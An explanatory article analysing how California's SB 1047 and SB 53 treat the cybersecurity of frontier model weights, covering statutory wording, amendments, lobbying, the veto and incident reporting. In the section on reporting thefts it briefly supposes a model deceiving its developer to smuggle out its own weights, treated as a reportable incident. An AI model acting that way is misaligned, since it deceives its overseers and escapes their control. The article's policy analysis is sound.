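# Securing frontier AI model weights under California's SB 1047 and SB 53

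## Model weights and the security duty in SB 1047

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The finished weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model without its developer. Two California bills dealt with the risk that someone would steal such a copy. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on February 7, 2024. Both houses had passed it by August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

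### Theft of weights and RAND's security levels

A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original and may not notice the theft. No one can recall the stolen copy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can shut down all the copies. The same is true of stolen weights once they spread.

The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers don't apply to a stolen copy, and further training can weaken the refusals built into the weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, gives figures that indicate the effort involved. It cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning (further training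 on new data) with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, some 65 million times as many. Changing a model's behaviour is a weaker result than removing a safeguard, but the gap suggests that a thief could alter a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build.

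*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. Possible thieves range from opportunistic criminals after money to well-funded state operations, according to a summary of the same title by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive helped to write the report. Security also depends on where the files are stored. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, outside the data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which are a definite thing to guard, with the know-how behind a model, which has no single digital form and can leak in a brief conversation.

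Nevo and colleagues also proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. In the *Security* talk's paraphrase, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for an organisation that is a priority target for a state's hackers.

The laboratories' positions on this scale are not public, as the same speaker pointed out, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. A detailed specification for the top level was still in development in 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May of that year, sets out requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly thwart the most capable state attackers.

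### What section 22603(a)(1) required

SB 1047 would have applied to covered models, which the final text defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models that a developer made by using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the duty would have applied to future models.

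Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". A model's weights are useless at the start of training but steadily become more useful, so a developer that added security only at release would have left months of valuable intermediate copies exposed. Section 22603(d) then required the developer to re-evaluate its protections every year.

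The bill left "administrative, technical, and physical" undefined. In security practice, these terms usually refer to staff rules and vetting, software and hardware defences, and guards and locks for buildings. The protections had to prevent unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification.

Unauthorized access covers more than theft, because an intruder can run the model on the developer's own servers without taking a copy. Misuse, which the bill also left undefined, plausibly extends to people with a legitimate login, such as an engineer who uses an unreleased model to prepare a cyberattack. The bill did define post-training modification, broadly, as any change to a model's capabilities, whether by fine-tuning, connecting it to tools or data, removing safeguards against hazardous misuse, or combining it with other software. The clause would have covered an insider who removed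 a model's refusals, even if the weights never left the company's own data centre.

The measures had to be "reasonable" and "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". Reasonableness is a familiar idea in American negligence law. As Mowshowitz explained it, the standard is based on what a reasonable person would do in the situation, which involves weighing costs against benefits, and judges and juries ultimately decide what it means. The second qualifier tied the level of protection to the model's risks, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have called for stronger protection than a model of the same size that could not.

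The bill did not tie these words to RAND's levels or any other technical standard. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer of the August text, stressed that developers were free to choose how to attain adequate cybersecurity. They had to consider, however, industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. California's Government Operations Agency was to add its own guidance by January 1, 2027, and could have used it to define the duty more specifically, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One seat on the board was for an expert in critical infrastructure cybersecurity. The guidance would have been advisory, so a court would still have made the final decision on whether a developer had met the duty.

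The clause required developers to take into account attacks by "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". SB 1047 defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that combines several kinds of attack, including physical intrusion and deception, usually to establish itself in an organisation's systems and extract information. The definition fits state hacking groups best, although it does not mention governments.

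SB 1047 required reasonable protections against these attackers, so a developer could have complied and still lost its weights to a determined state. A laboratory well short of SL5 could have argued that no comparable developer did better. Section 22606(b) gave that argument some support, because it made the quality of a developer's safety plan compared with its peers' plans relevant, though not conclusive, in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The Attorney General could have replied that the protections also had to match the risk, and that for a sufficiently dangerous model, standard industry practice was inadequate. The wording supports either reading, and no court resolved the question because the bill was vetoed.

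### Copies inside and outside the developer's control

Section 22603(a)(1) would have protected "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". It does not contain the word "weights", but in practice it would have covered them, since access to the weight files is access to the model. The definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy, so a backup in a second data centre would have needed the same protection as the original.

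The phrase "controlled by the developer" also limited the duty. If a developer published its weights, it no longer controlled the copies that other people downloaded and had no obligation to secure them. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* applied the same limit to the bill's separate requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. A developer that planned to publish its weights would still have had to secure them until then. A different provision, section 22603(c), barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable.

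A stolen copy is also outside the developer's control, so neither the security duty nor the shutdown requirement could have applied to it. Any case against the developer would have depended on the protections in place before the theft.

### How the state would have checked compliance

The main instrument was a written safety and security protocol, which each developer had to adopt before training. It had to explain how the developer would meet all its obligations under the bill, including the security duty, in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol and could redact only what it reasonably needed to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Many of the redactions would presumably have covered security details. The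 Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version, which the bill exempted from California's public records law.

From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have examined each developer every year. The auditor's report would have had to assess the steps the developer had taken, identify any breaches and evaluate internal controls. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. The state's binding rules for these audits were not due until January 1, 2027, so the first round would have relied on whatever auditors regarded as best practice, and there was little settled practice for securing weights.

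The bill also required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance. The statement had to include an estimate of the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient and an explanation of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's first use for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Later statements were due annually, but only while the model remained in commercial or public use. A laboratory might therefore not have had to file annual statements for a model it kept entirely for its own research, although such a model is an obvious target for theft. The audit requirement applied whether or not a model was in commercial or public use.

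Developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", counted from when they learned of it or had grounds for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The definition explicitly included the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of model weights, provided that the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A developer that lost a powerful model's weights to a foreign intelligence service would probably have had to report it. A theft with an unclear purpose is harder to classify, because the bill did not explain what would count as demonstrating an increase in risk, and the developer would have made the first judgement itself. Employees could have provided a partial check, since the bill protected them if they told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their employer was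 out of compliance.

### Penalties, and what the state could do without harm

Only the Attorney General could sue under these provisions. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for each later violation it was 30%. For a $100 million training run, the smallest the bill covered apart from fine-tuned models, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

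SB 1047 allowed a fine for a security violation only if the violation occurred on or after January 1, 2026, and either caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The bill did not settle whether theft of the developer's own weights counted. Read literally, the provision covers that case, so a developer whose weak security let someone steal its weights could have been fined even if the theft caused no other harm. The developer would surely have argued that the legislature meant losses to other people.

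Even if no harm or imminent threat had arisen, the Attorney General could ask a court to declare that the developer was breaking the law, or to issue an injunction ordering it to comply. The bill did not expressly require harm for either. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, however, Nathan Calvin cautioned that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called high but reachable. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill also listed monetary and punitive damages without an express trigger, but damages require a loss. A developer with poor security and no known break-in therefore faced, at worst, a court order to improve its security.

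### How the security clause changed in 2024

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times. The security clause in the February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to prevent "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model ..." from their custody. The protections had to be appropriate to the risks, which already included advanced persistent threats, but the clause did not use the word "reasonable". A developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility of hazardous capabilities in its model was exempt from this duty. The California Legislature's text of April 16, 2024 renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and left the security clause unchanged.

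The major change came in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the duty. The committee also deleted the passage about weights and added "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". It said the addition closed a loophole, since under the earlier wording a developer could have copied a model onto other hardware and treated the copy as an exempt derivative. In its discussion of the amendments, the committee gave no reason for deleting the passage about weights.

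The deletion probably mattered little for theft, which is unauthorized access by any ordinary reading, but more for accidents. An employee who mistakenly uploads weights to a public site has not obviously gained unauthorized access or misused the model. After June, only the incident definition still mentioned inadvertent release and escape.

"Reasonable" entered the clause at some point between the June committee text and the California Legislature's text of August 22, 2024. The rules on reporting, audits and penalties moved over the same months:

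| | February 7 draft | June 18 committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight thefts to report | All | Those that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | As in June |
| Recipient of reports | Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
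| Basis of the 10% and 30% fines | Development cost without labour | Development cost without labour | Cost of training compute |
| Harm or imminent risk needed for a fine | No | No | Yes |
| Harm or imminent risk needed for an injunction | Yes | Yes | No express condition |

In the February version, the state could have fined a developer for weak security before anything went wrong, but could have obtained an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final version reversed this, as the last two rows show, allowing injunctions before anything went wrong but fines only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Calvin attributed the new limit on fines to stakeholders' worries about premature enforcement. The August amendments also removed an express power for courts to order the deletion of a model and its weights. Such an order would have applied to whoever had violated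 the act, so it would have given a court little power over a copy held by a foreign thief.

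## The dispute over SB 1047's security duty and the veto

SB 1047's duty to protect model weights drew little direct criticism in 2024. Most opponents objected to the bill's liability rules, its shutdown requirement or any state regulation of AI, and several never mentioned cybersecurity. But Newsom had to sign or veto the bill as a whole, so the security duty still depended on the outcome of those other disputes.

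### Promises the laboratories had already made

Wiener often defended the bill as a way to turn existing promises into law. After the Assembly passed it 49 to 15, he said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) traced those commitments to the White House and an international summit in Seoul. He was writing there about testing models for dangerous abilities and reducing the risks, and did not discuss protecting weights.

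Two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made a similar argument with two other professors in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They wrote that large developers had already volunteered to take many of the bill's safety measures, but that California still needed a law because companies had "such massive incentives" to break their word.

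Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, supplied better evidence that the promises extended to security in a July 23 letter that listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic. These frameworks called for stronger safety and security measures once a model reached certain levels of danger, and 16 companies had agreed in Seoul to publish one. Each company set its own levels and measures, but a court could have found those measures inadequate under SB 1047. The security clause would therefore have done more than write the companies' promises into law.

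In a second letter to Newsom, sent on August 21, Anthropic (2024) explained why the promises might not be enough. Some companies still had no such policy and others had been vague about theirs. The public and lawmakers had no way to verify that a company was following its plan.

Wiener also presented the bill as good for national security. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), another release from his office, he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. He also argued that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only make the country safer. The security clause offered a more direct benefit, since a foreign state that steals a model gains its abilities without paying to develop them.

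### Whether national security belonged to Washington

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, also dated August 21. It argued that the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was a national security matter, best left to federal agencies with the necessary expertise. It warned that if states competed for the few qualified people, they would spread that expertise too thinly. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI objected to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for such risks, though it did not complain about the cybersecurity duty.

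OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to stolen weights. Federal intelligence agencies know far more than a state attorney general about how foreign hackers work, and much of that knowledge is secret, so a California court might have had to judge a laboratory's defences without it. But the laboratories hold the weights and have to guard them whichever government makes the rules, and SB 1047 would have required developers to consider federal guidance.

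Supporters of the bill mostly agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law. Wiener said so too, but he doubted that Congress would act and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Anthropic expected that within perhaps one to three years AI would have powerful abilities that people could misuse, and it did not think Congress would legislate in time. It suggested that California could draw on federal guidance in its own rules.

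Eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the opposite view. Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters wrote to Newsom on August 15 with their concerns, and according to OpenAI they urged him to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) shows that they thought the bill required too much of developers, who cannot fully control how customers use a product. That objection concerns liability for customers' behaviour and has little bearing on a duty to prevent theft.

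Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the state should defer to Congress on the subject, although they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference. They also argued that controls on the physical tools needed to build weapons would protect the public better than rules for AI models. Such controls could make a stolen model less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but they would not stop a thief from using the model to break into computer systems.

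### Anthropic and enforcement before harm

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if the legislature rewrote much of it. Anthropic wanted every developer of a covered model to publish a safety and security plan, but to decide for itself what the plan contained. Under this proposal, the state could have acted before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred and defects in the plan had contributed to it, the developer would have shared the liability.

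Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. Government rules written then could easily have required the wrong things.

The proposal would have weakened the cybersecurity clause considerably, although the letter did not single it out. A company could have published a poor security plan, followed it faithfully and faced no action until a disaster had happened or was imminent. This kind of deterrence is also poorly suited to theft, because a state that steals a model has every reason to keep quiet about it and may not use it for years. Investigators might never connect an eventual attack with the original break-in. Laboratories have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacked adequate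 incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

Two of Anthropic's smaller requests dealt more directly with weights or their theft. The first was to replace court-ordered deletion of weights with "Full Securing", in which a developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those to a high security standard. The legislature removed the express deletion power without adopting the substitute. The second was to allow 15 days to report safety incidents, which included some thefts of weights. Anthropic argued that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the emergency, but the bill kept that deadline.

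By August 21, Anthropic considered the amended bill "halfway between" its own proposal and the original, and believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors working under binding state rules would check compliance with the entire bill. Injunctions and audits were the main tools the bill would have given California to address weak security before a theft.

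Yet Anthropic did not think publication was enough by itself. It warned Newsom that companies could then "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as liability, private regulators or insurance rules, and thought prescriptive standards might make sense in as little as two or three years.

### Published weights and the fear of liability

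Investors and business groups worried most about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Unlike most of the bill's opponents, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in open-source AI, cited the security clause itself. In a letter of August 2, the firm listed the cybersecurity protections among several "expensive and burdensome" obligations that it said would hurt start-ups. It argued that even young companies now exceeded the bill's $100 million threshold, but its evidence was mostly the sums that start-ups had raised from investors, while the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model.

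The firm also argued that the bill would make AI less secure. It said that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism much as they exploit a backdoor in encryption, and that competitors or criminals could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final bill reduced the risk from records requests by exempting unredacted safety protocols from the public records law. The shutdown mechanism was a reasonable engineering concern, although a developer that runs a model on its own servers can presumably stop it without building a remote switch into the weights.

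The larger complaint was that developers would be liable for what other people did with a published model. In a veto request of September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies gave the example of a stranger who trains an open model on weapons data that the original developer never used. They compared the developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car. In an August 7 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren had predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, although a federal report had just advised against restricting access to published weights.

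This fear had little basis in the security clause, which covered only copies that the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz found a gap in the July wording of the separate shutdown requirement, where the limit to controlled copies seemed to apply to a model's derivatives but not to the model itself. The security clause could have been read the same way, but that argument would probably have failed, because a stranger's unmodified download counted as a derivative and the limit therefore applied to it. The August text closed the gap by applying the shutdown requirement's limit to both models and derivatives. Mowshowitz concluded in the *Guide to SB 1047* that critics had the matter backwards and that open models had a special exemption.

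Open developers had more reason to worry about other parts of the bill. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and as Mowshowitz explained, they remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The standard was still reasonable care, so the Chamber was wrong to call developers "automatically liable". Any liability would have come from the decision to publish. A developer that planned to publish its weights could have argued that modest security was appropriate in the meantime, since a thief would gain only a few months. That argument would have been much weaker before testing had shown that the model was safe to publish.

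### Whether any company can keep out a state's hackers

*A major flaw in SP1047 re APTs and sophisticated threat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacked the security clause more pointedly. Its author argued that nobody can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because both software and people have weaknesses. The bill would still have held the AI company responsible, while licence terms protected the firms that sold it faulty security products. The author also saw the required outside auditor as a way in for attackers, since few employees would hesitate to open an attachment from their auditor. The author wanted the federal government to regulate software vendors first.

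The premise was fair, since no laboratory in 2024 could have promised to stop the most capable states, but the bill did not require such a promise. Commenters under the post pointed out that the clause called for protections "appropriate in light of the risks" and did not impose strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. One commenter said laboratories would be fined for failing to implement protections, not for being compromised.

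The author had quoted an earlier version of the clause. The final version also described the protections as "reasonable", which strengthened the commenters' case. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarised the duty in the passed bill as protections "reasonably designed" to prevent unauthorized access. The developer would have had to put suitable measures in place for that purpose, but sincere effort would not have been enough if a reasonable developer would have done more.

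The author replied that investigators would almost certainly blame the laboratory after a break-in unless it could prove that a security vendor had been negligent. In an ordinary civil case, however, the Attorney General would have had to prove the laboratory's failure. Hindsight could still hurt the laboratory, because a missing precaution looks obvious once an attacker has exploited it, and a jury may forget the many other weaknesses the laboratory fixed. The commenters disagreed about whether contracts could spread the risk. One expected large AI companies to negotiate better terms and buy insurance. Another noted that after a faulty product from the security firm CrowdStrike caused worldwide disruption, the firm was relying on terms that capped its liability at twice a customer's annual bill.

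A court would also have needed a way to decide what was reasonable. Lofgren complained that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist. Wiener answered that the institute had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of AI models, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never legislate. Both were thinking mainly of tests for dangerous abilities, but computer security is a much older field, and California's lawmakers were familiar with its vocabulary. In 2025, for example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill that would have required "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for personal information handled by AI systems.

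A court could have used expert witnesses and evidence of other laboratories' practices to recognise a serious failure, such as leaving weights on a laptop where any employee could copy them. It would have had much less guidance in judging a well-defended laboratory that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service, because the bill adopted no technical standard such as RAND's levels.

### What Newsom's veto message left out

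In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, Newsom (2024) did not mention model weights, theft or the cybersecurity duty. His main objection was to the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

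These reasons apply poorly to the security duty. Training cost is a fairly good measure of what a thief saves by stealing a model, even if it may be a crude measure of danger. A hostile state could train a cheap, specialised model itself, so it would gain less by stealing one. The exception is a small model that depends on rare data or unusual expertise, which might be well worth stealing but which the bill would not have covered. The setting in which a developer uses its model matters even less, because a thief would use the model in a different setting and could steal it before the developer had any customers.

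Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he accepted some of the bill's purpose and did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He also disagreed with anyone who thought the state had no role in the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

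Newsom pointed to forthcoming guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and his administration's studies of threats to critical infrastructure as alternatives. Neither would have required developers to protect their weights. Lofgren welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the issue should be handled at the federal level.

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while the legislature could still amend the text. He said the laboratories' commitments were admirable but unenforceable. He expected to work with Newsom's new group of AI experts on legislation the following year.

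## What SB 53 requires for model weights

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. The report took no position on any bill, but called it a clear priority for developers to disclose how well they can secure "unreleased model weights", and the legislature used the same phrase in SB 53.

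### From mandates to disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues discussed security in a single paragraph. They wrote that weights are valuable and many products depend on them, but that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used several known protections, such as access controls and systems for detecting insider threats. They did not propose a minimum level of protection.

They did not oppose mandates in general. They pointed out that California's building code sets even the height of stairs, and builders still put up homes every day. They also wrote that disclosure is often insufficient without independent checks, and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

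Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. On July 8, Wiener added requirements to publish safety and security plans and to report serious incidents. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said the additions built on the report and would turn voluntary commitments into law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 16 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, that traces the cybersecurity requirement directly to the report. The report was probably not the only reason for the change, since the veto had already made a second set of mandates risky. But it gave Wiener a list of disclosures that the governor's own experts had recommended.

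The legislature chose to rely more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, arguing that no teacher would let students grade their own exams. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated September 11, lists the removal of those audits among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

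### What a developer must publish and follow

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duty on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. Section 22757.12(a)(7) requires the framework to describe the company's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders.

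Under SB 53, the developer chooses its practices and must then follow them. Suppose a company writes that two employees must approve any copying of its weights. If one engineer can copy them alone, the company is in breach, even if nobody has stolen anything. If the company never promised two-person approval, the same weakness would not be a breach. A court applying SB 53 compares the company's conduct with the company's own document, whereas under SB 1047 it would have judged whether the protections were reasonable.

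SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's framework. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the developer does not have to adopt any particular one, such as RAND's security levels. The committee's September analysis describes a duty to explain "whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risks, which suggests that a developer could comply by admitting that its security is weak. The July draft required companies to describe their practices "in specific detail", but the final law dropped that phrase, which leaves room for vague descriptions that are easier to write and harder to violate.

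The clause is also narrower than SB 1047's. It mentions modification and transfer but not access, so it does not clearly cover an intruder who runs a model on the developer's servers without copying or changing it. The revenue threshold excludes a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little, although its weights may be just as valuable to a thief. Because SB 53 defines weights as the parameters of a frontier model, a partly trained model that has not yet passed 10^26 operations may fall outside the clause.

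SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework whether or not it has deployed anything. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as focused on the deployment stage, which is not quite right for weights. But SB 53 did drop SB 1047's requirement that security be in place before training began.

### Which weights are "unreleased"

SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The word could describe weights the developer has never published, or the weights of a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The difference matters because many leading developers sell access to a model while keeping its weights private.

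If "unreleased" means unpublished, the clause covers a commercial model as long as its weights stay private. It excludes only published weights, which nobody needs to steal, although an insider could still tamper with the copy the developer runs for its customers.

If "unreleased" in SB 53 means "not yet deployed", a developer would have to describe how it secures a model's weights before launch but not after. A thief would gain about as much from copying the weights a day after launch as a day before.

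The law gives this narrower reading some support. Before deploying a model, a developer must publish a report that includes its "release date", even if the weights will stay private, so "release" there seems to mean deployment. But the legislature also defined "deploy", and could have used it in the security clause if it had meant undeployed models. The narrower reading also fits poorly with the working group's reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues justified the priority partly by the many applications that depend on model weights, and few applications depend on a model that outsiders cannot use. They also treated releasing a model and publishing its weights as separate matters. Since courts must interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes, "unpublished" is the better reading.

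Some cases would remain unclear even then, such as weights that a developer has licensed to a single customer. A company can avoid the problem by promising in its framework to protect all its private weights, because it has to comply with the whole framework.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the unredacted plan. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General would presumably have to rely on general investigative powers or evidence from a lawsuit.

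The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. A company would break this rule if it advertised two-person approval while knowing that its engineers bypass it. The ban does not cover a company that overestimates its defences in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The state does not have to show any harm. In that respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, which allowed fines only after certain harms or in response to an imminent threat. But SB 53 does not expressly let the Attorney General seek an injunction, which was SB 1047's main remedy for weak security before a theft.

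Under the July committee amendments, a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could have brought a fine of $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. A knowing violation without such a risk could have brought a fine of no more than $100,000. The final cap is therefore lower for the worst repeat offenders and higher for some lesser violations. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a security failure that lasts six months could be one violation or many.

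Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in November 2025 that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions, and ARI expected it to act only in fairly egregious cases. The problem is especially serious for security because outsiders cannot inspect the servers that hold a model's weights, even when they can test the model through a public chatbot.

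### When a developer must report a theft

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed a reportable theft would break the law but not face a fine.

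A separate 24-hour rule does little to help. Once a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, the rule, read literally, does not apply even if the thief is about to use the model in an attack.

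The law's other kinds of incident cover a few more cases, though not an ordinary theft by a foreign spy. If a model deceived its developer to smuggle out its own weights, the developer might have to report it before anyone was injured, as long as the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a stolen model later carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage, that might count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

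Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of weights "should be a huge, huge red flag for authorities" because it leads to the later injuries. She preferred New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, which would have required a report once there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had used a similar test.

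Bommasani and colleagues offered some support for a narrow rule by recommending that reporting start with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields had made important reports hard to find. But they also noted that reporting systems elsewhere collect near misses, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is much like one. Few companies train frontier models, so reports of stolen weights would be unlikely to overwhelm a state agency.

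The injury condition was added late in the bill's progress. The July 8 draft required developers to report any unauthorized access to weights or theft of them, and the committee's July 16 amendments did not change that rule. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's history, shows only two later rounds of amendments, on September 2 and September 5, so the condition must have been added in one of them. The committee's September analysis includes it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported more generally that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

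The same September amendments left the law with two definitions of a critical safety incident by adding one to the whistleblower chapter, which had none of its own in July. The added definition includes thefts of weights that cause "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as those that cause death or injury. The committee's September analysis gives only the other, narrower definition and does not mention the difference. The difference may have been a drafting oversight.

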